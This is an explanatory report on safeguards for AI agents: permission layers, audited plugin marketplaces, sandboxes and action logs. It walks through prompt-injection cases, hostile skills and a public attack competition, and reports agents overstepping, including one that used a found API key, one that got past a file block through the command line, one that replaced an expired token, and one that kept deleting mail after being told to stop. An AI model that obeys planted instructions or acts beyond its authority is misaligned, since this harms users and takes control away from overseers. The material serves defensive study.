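# Limited permissions, audited plugin marketplaces, action logs and sandboxes as safeguards for AI agents

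## What AI agents can do and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. With the right tools, it can read and send email, edit files, browse the web and run commands. These actions affect real accounts and machines, so an error or a successful attack can make the user lose data or money.

Security specialists have proposed four safeguards outside the model: limits on what an agent may do, audited marketplaces for add-ons, logs of every action, and sandboxes, enclosed environments that restrict what the agent can reach.

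### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or delete a file by itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) described the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, and most agents follow the same pattern. If a user asks an agent to find a dentist's appointment in the mail and add it to the calendar, the model writes the tool calls and the harness runs them.

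1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call might name the mail search tool and the word "dentist".
3. The harness runs the search and gets back, say, three messages.
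4. The harness appends those messages to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.
5. The model returns another tool call, this time for the calendar, and the harness runs that too. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further call.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each call passes through the harness, where software can refuse or record the action regardless of what the model has produced. The weak point is step 4, where the three messages enter the same prompt as the user's request, so an email from a stranger reaches the model by much the same route as an instruction from the user.

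### OpenClaw

Much of the debate about agent security in 2026 has concerned OpenClaw, a free and open-source personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as Warelay in November 2025 and, after several name changes, settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By early March, about 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now looks after it.

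Users run OpenClaw on their own machines and talk to it through chat services such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. The software sends its prompts to an external language model, such as Claude or GPT. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a central program called the Gateway routes each incoming message to the right agent and conversation, and the harness then builds the prompt from a base text, a list of installed skills and some background files. The loop described above then runs. Timers can also start the loop, by default every 30 minutes, so the agent may act without a new request.

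OpenClaw, an AI agent, can have broad access to its user's computer and accounts. The blogger thezvi, in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, quotes a list by Rahul Sood that includes full command-line access to the machine, a browser with the user's logged-in sessions, the file system, email, calendar and a memory that persists between conversations. Sood argued that this access is the purpose of the product. OpenClaw's developers say such an agent deserves more scrutiny than anything its users have installed before, but they ship it with sandboxing and command approvals switched off.

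### Plugins, skills and tool servers

A plugin is any third-party add-on that gives an agent new abilities. Some plugins are code that loads directly into the harness. Others are tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to the agent, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, connecting a weather server to Codex adds a forecast tool to the list of tools in the model's prompt. The server may run on the user's machine or on its publisher's.

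A skill is a plugin made of written instructions for the model, often with scripts. In OpenClaw, each skill is a folder with the instructions in a text file. The harness puts the name, description and location of each eligible skill into the prompt, and the model can open the full instructions when a task requires them. Users share skills through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

Skills differ from ordinary software in two ways that matter for security. First, a conventional program does what its code specifies, and a reviewer can read that code, whereas the model interprets a skill's instructions together with the rest of the prompt, so their effect varies with the model and the task. Second, a skill runs with the agent's access, so a few sentences of plain English can direct the agent to any mailbox or password it can reach, without any malicious code.

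A skill's instructions can also change. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, spread through a skill. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the skill told each agent to fetch a page from the Moltbook site every four hours or so and follow the instructions on it. Anyone who took over the site could have given instructions to every agent that had joined. OpenClaw's developers advise users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

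### Hostile text and prompt injection

Harm can come from four sources: hostile text that the agent reads, a hostile plugin, a mistake, and an agent that exceeds its authority in order to finish a task. Researchers have studied hostile text the most.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions planted in the material it reads as if its user had written them. Willison, who helped coin the term in 2022, took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks exploit systems that mix trusted instructions with untrusted content. Willison (2025) explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. Developers label the material, as when Codex assigns roles of differing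 weight to the items in its prompt and OpenClaw wraps outside content in boundary markers. However, the labels are also just input to the model, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

Restricting who can message an agent gives only partial protection. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most chat channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. This stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it does not screen the web pages, attachments and emails that the agent opens while working.

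Attackers have used planted instructions to manipulate AI agents. Krebs on Security (2026) reported an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort incoming reports about their software. A planted instruction set off a chain of events that ended with OpenClaw being installed on thousands of machines without consent and with full system access. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described a firm that used agents to review its security logs. Intruders hid an instruction in their own web traffic, and the agent stopped recording their activity.

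Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*) ran a public competition with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes to measure how often such attacks succeed. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains the attacker's text, which is meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user. Across 41 scenarios and 13 models, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

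Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 tries at 0.5 percent would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and eight tries at 8.5 percent would give slightly better than even odds. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. Unlike most real attackers, however, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

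A planted instruction can also enter the agent's stored memory and influence its behaviour weeks later, which is called memory poisoning. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, researchers have so far demonstrated the technique more than attackers have used it.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when prompt injection can lead to stolen data. An agent is exposed if it combines three things:

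- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out through the outward channel. Each of these three elements may look harmless alone. Users often combine them without noticing, because they connect tools from different sources and a single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a tool server for GitHub that could read public comments written by anyone, open the user's private code and publish proposed changes.

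In normal use, OpenClaw has all three parts of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Some owners bought a separate computer for it so that it could not damage their main one, but they still connected it to their private email, and Willison observed that all three parts were still present.

Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three, and the outward channel is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomed it because the limits are deterministic and do not depend on a model's judgement. The remedy only addresses data theft, because an agent can mark a deadline email as read or delete a folder without an outward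 channel.

### Hostile plugins

An attacker who publishes a hostile plugin does not have to wait for the agent to come across a planted message, because the user installs the instructions. Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components, including skills and tool servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reported that 44 percent of the skills the company flagged as suspicious contained instructions to send data out, and that none ran code on installation, which is what conventional scanners look for. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," said Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads research at the company. These figures cover only flagged skills, so they do not show how common such skills are overall, and Ox Security sells protection against them. It is well established that hostile skills reach users.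 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was still finding them on ClawHub between February and May 2026.

### Mistakes and exceeded authority

AI agents can cause harm without an attacker. Willison treats accidental damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, as a separate problem from prompt injection. An agent can also leak data during normal use. IMDA, Singapore's government agency for the digital sector, warned that OpenClaw may send messages, files and emails to the company that runs the external model without the user's knowledge.

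An agent exceeds its authority when it pursues the user's goal by means the user never authorized. One OpenClaw agent received a voice message that it had no ready way to process. It converted the audio, found an OpenAI access key on the machine and used the key to pay for a transcription. Willison lists this among the feats that made people want the product, and the agent's owner may well have been pleased. Using the key this way would be a breach if it belonged to an employer. In another case, a computer science student, Jack Luo, had his agent explore services built for agents and later discovered that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches.

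Restrictions on one tool may not hold if the agent can do the same thing with another. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor tested Antigravity, a Google coding tool whose file-reading functions refused to open certain protected files. When the agent, following a planted instruction, was refused access to one of these files, it read the file through the command line instead.

### Four safeguards outside the model

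The four safeguards act outside the model because defences inside it have not been reliable against determined attackers. Models have improved, and OpenClaw's developers now describe the choice of model as a meaningful protection. But OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page also cites published success rates above 80 percent against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. Training on more attacks does not reliably help, and *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that it left agents easier to hijack.

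The best evidence that agents can resist injection attacks is a summer 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic. It covered the company's newer models in Claude Code, its coding agent, running in "auto mode", where software approves or blocks actions in the user's place. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison called for more independent confirmation and doubted that any automated check of this kind could catch a harmful package presented as a routine installation step.

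Li, Li and Li (2026) argue that an agent's boundaries should hold even when it is acting on malicious instructions. OpenClaw's developers similarly write in their security guidance, "assume the model can be manipulated". In early practical advice, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told IT Brew that nobody should give OpenClaw serious access. For those who insisted, Sherrets recommended granting the fewest privileges possible, such as letting the agent read mail but not write it, and running its commands in a sandbox.

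The first of these recommendations is the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task requires. Software outside the model, called a permission layer, can enforce this rule by deciding which actions and resources the agent may use. The four safeguards cover different harms, and only the plugin audit is specific to a single harm.

| Safeguard | How it works | Harms it targets |
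|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A permission layer refuses actions and resources that the task does not require | Hostile text, honest mistakes, exceeded authority; also limits what a hostile skill can do |
| Audited plugin marketplace | People, scanners or test runs check a plugin before or after the marketplace lists it | Hostile plugins |
| Sandbox | An enclosed environment limits the files, network connections and credentials within reach | Damage from all four sources, once a harmful action is under way |
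| Action log | The harness or operating system records what the agent did, when and with whose authority | Blocks none directly; helps people detect and trace all four, including actions missing from the agent's reply |

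## Limiting the permissions an agent holds

A permission layer controls which actions and resources an agent may use. It can be part of the harness or of a gateway between the agent and its tools, and in either place it can refuse a tool call before the call runs. The service that receives the request can also act as a permission layer by rejecting anything the agent's credential does not cover. A credential is whatever a service accepts as proof of authority, such as a password, a key, or an access token, which is a string of characters that software presents in place of the user's password. A model that follows a planted instruction can still request anything, but it gets only what the layer allows.

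### What "permissionless" means

Proposals for agent safeguards sometimes mention "permissionless layers", a term with no settled meaning in writing on agent security. It is most usefully read as a part of an agent system that holds no standing permissions, meaning access that remains when no task needs it. The layer starts with no permissions and must obtain each one when a task requires it.

"Permissionless" can describe an agent that starts with no access, but in writing on blockchains it means nearly the opposite, that anyone may take part without approval. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* uses it this way to describe digital payments on an open network, where a developer can charge for a service without signing an agreement with a payment company. An agent that is permissionless in this sense faces fewer checks than usual. Some writers on agent safety may use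 the word to mean "permission layer". Anyone who sees it in a product description needs to check whether the agent starts with no access or whether nobody has to approve what it does.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, underlie permission layers and apply directly to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder valued least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when there is no attacker.

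Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A permission layer fails this test if it guards one route to a file but leaves another open, as Google's Antigravity did by leaving protected files readable through the command line. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a commentary by the access-control company Permit.io, the US National Security Agency describes a similar weakness in agent systems, where attackers exploit approvals that a system granted at startup and kept reusing.

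Organizations have found least privilege hard to maintain even for people, whose access tends to accumulate as they change jobs. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), predicts that agents will make this worse. An employee may never use unnecessary access, but an agent working towards a broadly worded goal tries one path after another and may find a forgotten permission or an abandoned password.

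### The agent as a confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains how a program with legitimate access can misuse it. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could save usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The operating system could not distinguish the compiler's own writes from those it made on a customer's behalf.

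An agent that runs as its user is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the user's login, but its instructions come from the user and from every email, web page and document it opens. If a planted instruction leads the agent to forward a contract to a stranger, the mail service receives a valid request in the user's name and sends the contract.

An agent's attempt to help a user can have the same effect as an attack. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that a deadline was close. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. If it had been running under a shared administrator account, as some companies allow for convenience,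 the log would have shown a legitimate change by an administrator without identifying the person who wanted it.

People nevertheless give agents their own logins, which NIST calls a common pattern. Some security officials are unwilling to do this. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," said Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

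The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person send both its own identity and that person's with each request. The service then allows only actions that both are permitted to take, and the log records both names. An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, runs under its own identity alone. Thakker would let a ticket-sorting agent read the queue but change only the routing and labels.

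Giving an agent an identity separate from its user's makes its actions traceable and stops it from inheriting all of the user's access. This does not fully prevent an attacker from misusing the agent's access. For example, if both the user and the agent may read the whole mailbox, a planted instruction can still direct the agent to any message in it.

### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants access to it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and would have had no capability for the billing file to pass on. Most operating systems instead keep a list of who may use each file and check the identity of the program requesting access, which is why the compiler's own permission applied even when it was acting on a customer's request.

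Access tokens on the web resemble capabilities, but many grant very broad access. An API key, the fixed string that many services issue to programs, often gives access to the entire service. Such a key is hard to forge but easy to copy, and NIST notes that keys and tokens are found unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them.

Even well-made capabilities help little if the agent holds many of them. If an agent has separate tokens for the mailbox, the calendar and the file store, an attacker can persuade it to use any of the three. The protection depends on how few capabilities the agent holds when it reads hostile text.

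### Zero standing privilege

Zero standing privilege is the practice of granting access only while a task needs it. The agent's default set of permissions is empty, and each grant goes through the same steps:

1. The agent requests permission for a particular action on a particular resource, and the request identifies the task and the person who set it.
2. A policy service outside the model compares the request with its rules.
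3. If the request passes, the service issues a credential for that action and resource, valid for a few minutes.
4. The agent uses the credential, which expires when the time runs out or the task ends.

*Zero Standing Privileges*, a guide from Permit.io, gives the example of an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. Its token lasts ten minutes and names the employee who delegated the work. The token lets the agent read purchase orders and two specific invoices, but not change anything.

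Least privilege limits how much access a program has, and zero standing privilege limits when it has that access. A developer who keeps read-only access to a live system for three months, but needs it only for one 20-minute debugging session, may satisfy least privilege while breaking zero standing privilege. Brief access can also break least privilege if it is too broad. In the guide's words: "A five-minute root token is still a root token". Root is the account that can do anything on a machine.

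A short-lived token is only one part of the scheme, and on its own it can be misused until it expires. An agent that makes one call a second can make 3,600 calls with a token that lasts an hour. A single-use token stops working after the first request. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which lets software renew its access without another login. Thakker points out in Help Net Security that an agent holding both the access token and the refresh token has a long-lived secret. He suggests tying each token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy does not work on another machine.

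### Moving one meeting

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at 10. The meeting's description, written by someone outside the company, contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it. The harm depends on the credential the agent holds. The table compares a token for the user's whole account, including mail, with a hypothetical single-use token that can change only the start and end times of that meeting.

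| What the hijacked agent attempts | Full account token | Single-use token for one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the user's email to a stranger | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete other meetings | Succeeds | Fails |
| Add an outsider to the budget meeting | Succeeds | Fails, because the token covers only the times |
| Move the budget meeting to the wrong day | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the token also fixes the new time |
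| Make further changes an hour later | Succeeds until the token expires or the user cancels it | Fails after the first use |
| Report that the meeting has moved when it has not | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The single-use token limits the possible damage to one misplaced meeting instead of the loss of a mailbox. It cannot ensure that the agent reports honestly to its user, because the agent needs no permission to write something false.

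The agent also needs some read access to find the meeting, so a real system would issue at least two grants. The planted text can't change the entry or the new time if the policy service sets both from the user's request before the agent reads the description. But if the agent reads the description before asking for a token, it can ask for one that covers a different meeting, and the policy service may have no reason to refuse.

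Biometric Update describes a workflow for access requests that gives an agent single-use authority. The workflow takes the user's identity from the login session and the target from a catalogue, then shows the user exactly what the agent will submit. After the user confirms, the system records the agent, the account, the resource and the one permitted action. The receiving service accepts a matching request once. If its reply is lost, an identical retry returns the original receipt instead of creating a second request, which makes single-use authority more practical on unreliable networks.

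### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft uses single-use authority in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) In August 2026, after a year in production, Microsoft published an account of the design by two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal. They had rebuilt the system after four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

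- In an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub expired. The agent worked out from its own source code how to obtain another, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's secret in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
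- It had orders to make five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent shut a machine down anyway, because the situation resembled an earlier one in which that had been safe.

In the GitHub case the token was short-lived, as good practice recommends, but the agent replaced it. Microsoft responded by letting the agent use credentials without holding them. Programs in the agent's sandbox now receive an opaque handle, a placeholder worthless by itself. When a program sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the handle and substitutes a real, short-lived credential. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use, so a handle for sending a change to one code repository cannot open another repository or give administrator rights over the same one. Such a handle is close to a capability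 in Hardy's sense.

The checks on the handle are essential. Thakker warns in Help Net Security that a proxy that attaches credentials to whatever the agent sends is itself a confused deputy. Such a proxy keeps the secret from leaking, but a hijacked agent can still use the credentials' full authority.

Because Azure SRE Agent serves whole teams, a junior employee might ask it for something that only an administrator may do, or teach it a habit that takes effect later in an administrator's session. Microsoft's rule is therefore that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent may never widen it. Before the model starts work, the caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available. If the agent's own access doesn't allow an action, an administrator can lend it temporary permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the result names the administrator,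 and the action still fails if the administrator also lacks the necessary access.

Parts of the design were unfinished in August. In production, the agent could read without approval, every change required a person's approval, and the system blocked deletions. A filter to remove secrets from tool output, which addresses the third failure, was in internal trials. The fourth failure is harder to prevent, because the agent was permitted to shut the machine down and no limit on its permissions would have stopped it. Microsoft was still building a separate check of the operation, its target and the evidence for it to handle such cases. The engineers had also recently closed a gap like Antigravity's, where an action blocked through one tool remained available through another channel.

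Microsoft's account shows that single-use authority can work in a large commercial service without rewriting the standard tools the agent uses. It provides much less evidence about resistance to attack, because the engineers published no figures on how often the controls stop a harmful action.

### When nobody can scope the task in advance

To apply least privilege, someone must know what the task requires. A request to arrange next week's travel may involve the mailbox, the calendar, an airline's website and a payment card, and often neither the user nor the agent knows which of these it will need until the work is under way. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

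Tight limits also make agents less useful. Okta, which sells identity-management software, ran 10,000 simulated attacks on different kinds of agent. Agents with broad access could do substantial work but were vulnerable to prompt injection that spread across systems. The agents that resisted every attack were little more than single-purpose apps. Okta attributes OpenClaw's success to its broad access.

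Okta answers the objection by proposing that access be decided as the task unfolds. An agent summarizing one email gets access to that email, not the whole mailbox, and makes a new request if it then needs the calendar. Researchers have also tried to generate suitable rules dynamically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) compares two such systems: Progent, whose policies can change in response to the user's prompts, and Conseca, which divides the work between two agents.

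This approach moves the difficulty from the person who sets up the agent to whatever writes the policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no existing solution is perfect. Fixed rules require very exact specifications, and a second model that judges the first one's output is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. Much of the research also sets one policy for a whole product, which gives individual users no say.

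A less strict approach is to allow some standing permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes granting them by default for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, and treating other tasks more strictly. Default grants would spare the policy service many trivial decisions. The paper still calls for permissions narrower than a whole tool or database, such as read-only access to certain rows. The weakness of this approach is that a routine action can also be part of an attack, since stealing data from a mailbox starts with reading it.

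Dividing a task into separate permissions can also help. Thakker would let an agent that manages computer infrastructure draft and test changes, but applying them would require a separate permission and the same review as a human engineer's work. The agent would keep most of its usefulness, since drafting is most of the labour.

A smaller objection is that checking every action takes time. *Zero Standing Privileges* recommends running the policy service close to the agent and approving small bundles of actions in advance, such as reading five records, calling two tools and editing one ticket within ten minutes. A system may reuse stored decisions to save time only if each one includes the task, the resource and the expiry time. Without the task, permission granted for one task can be used for another. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the danger of leaving out the expiry time in remembered checks,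 where a stored decision can stay in use after the authority for it has ended.

Approving each step separately can still allow harm. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that let instructions hidden in an email make the assistant gather company files and send their contents out through trusted Microsoft domains. Okta points out that the assistant had permission for every step, and the harm came from the combination. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025, before attackers had used it widely. A permission layer that checks requests one at a time can miss such a sequence, so it must also consider what the agent has already read, or one part of the lethal trifecta must be removed from the agent.

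Permission limits therefore suit narrow, repeated jobs best. The support-ticket agent needs the same few permissions every day, so an administrator can write them down once. A general personal assistant benefits most from limits because it has access to so much, but it is also the hardest agent to write them for.

### Standards for agent identity

A calendar service that accepts only an all-purpose key cannot use a token that limits an agent to one entry, even if the permission layer issues one. Common standards are meant to solve this, and several that engineers developed for people and ordinary software already cover part of what agents need.

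| Standard | What it does for an agent |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user give software an access token instead of a password; the Model Context Protocol relies on it |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Lets the agent act for a user under its own identity, with both identities on record |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Let a request name one action on one resource, such as changing the time of one meeting |
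| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of a grant along a chain of agents and services, so that access can narrow at each step |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to its holder, so that a stolen copy is useless |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity |
| AuthZEN | Gives software a common way to ask a separate policy service for a decision |

Adoption has been slow. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains some of the main login standards, told NIST in March that users and agents expect fine-grained results from an access infrastructure that is still maturing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes permission frameworks for agents because existing systems for human users do not fully account for agents' speed, scale and behaviour.

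NIST has done much of the coordinating work. Its February concept paper listed calendar management as a possible test case and drew more than 600 responses. In September NIST finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and on October 27 it released ten design principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST thinks stopping a confused deputy requires several of these principles together: proper delegation, least privilege, a policy kept apart from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

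NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans to run laboratory demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with worked implementations, but it was still gathering comments on the project in late 2026.

The concept paper focused on businesses, which can register their agents and control the systems around them. Personal agents are harder to cover. A shop or a bank has no control over a customer's assistant, and if the customer has shared a password with it, the bank may not be able to tell the assistant from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials for agents that stay linked to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents until the secure method is also easy.

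## Deciding whether each action may run

An agent can misuse a permission it legitimately holds, as Microsoft's repair agent did when it shut down a virtual machine too early. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions it may take there. Each action therefore needs a check just before it runs. The check can apply fixed rules, ask a person, or trace where the data behind the action came from.

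### An instruction in a conversation is not a rule

Many users try to control an agent by telling it what not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026), but on her real inbox the agent started deleting her mail.

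Yue blames the size of the real inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, which in this case left out her order to wait. Willison (2026) reproduced her screenshot, in which she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 tells it to stop, while it keeps issuing commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

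Yue's order was only text in the prompt, so it worked only as long as the text was still there and the model followed it. Her later messages to stop also depended on the model following them. If the harness had a rule to hold every deletion until she confirmed it, that rule would have survived the compression, because the harness does not take its rules from the conversation. OpenClaw has command approvals of this kind, but they are off by default.

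### Fixed rules

A fixed rule determines whether the harness allows a tool call, refuses it or asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical set of rules in the company's coding agent. The harness always allows calls that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. In auto mode it also allows edits inside the project folder, where the user can review and reverse them. Users can add their own rules for particular commands. Anything else, including web requests and most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), goes to a further check.

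Fixed rules give the same result every time, and nothing written in an email can override them. But they usually match the form of a call, while the harm depends on its effect. A rule that allows the agent to run Python allows any program the agent can write in Python. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them, are enough to put private documents on a public network drive.

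Users also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is running.

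### Human approval and approval fatigue

When no rule decides whether an action may run, the harness can ask the user, and users nearly always agree. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. These rates alone are weak evidence of careless approval, because most prompts concern routine commands. However, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or plans may contain more to object to.

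Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving too many requests. To measure it, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so people working on real projects may do better. Anthropic also published the result in support of its move to automated approval. Even so, human approval is a poor last line of defence, because most testers did not refuse the dangerous command.

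The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask only about actions that the user cannot undo or that reach outside the system. Sandboxing makes this practical. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Commands inside the sandbox ran without a prompt, and the user was notified only when the agent tried to reach something outside it.

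Auto mode hands routine approvals to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and it withholds tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

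Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the testers' dangerous commands. It blocked 83 percent of a harder set of 52 actions, which Anthropic had collected earlier from its own employees' sessions and in which the agent had overstepped while trying to help. It also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check identified the danger but treated the user's words as permitting more than they did. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

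Anthropic acknowledges that any check based on probabilities will miss something, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode is a clear improvement for users who approved prompts without reading them or had turned them off, but it may be worse for those who read each one.

Asking less often also requires guessing well which actions are safe without approval. Beurer-Kellner et al. argue that letting an email assistant write freely to colleagues and ask only about outsiders stops data from leaving the company, but lets a hijacked agent ask a colleague to approve a risky change or ignore a security alert. They add that an attentive user can miss an attack, because an email can carry stolen data in invisible characters.

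### Approving the exact action

An approval also needs to specify exactly what may be sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare two kinds of approval. In the first, the harness treats a user's approval of a reply as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains. A planted instruction can then make the agent use that permission to send private data, after which the harness refuses to send the reply the user approved. In the second, the approval covers only the exact reply, so the harness refuses anything different. The attacker then learns nothing from the messages themselves, although someone who can time them precisely may still learn whether the private data matches the reply.

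*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) shows how to enforce exact approval. For example, when an agent proposes to email an invoice to a manager, a gateway outside the model records the recipient, channel, user and document version in a fixed format. It then computes a short code that changes if any of these details changes, and a policy engine approves that code. A separate program, the only one able to send the email, recomputes the code and refuses to send if the code differs, has expired or has already been used. In the paper's tests, this program rejected all 25 manipulated requests and accepted all four legitimate ones.

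### CaMeL

A person who approves the exact details of a payment may still not know that the account number came from a stranger. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, automatically tracks where data came from.

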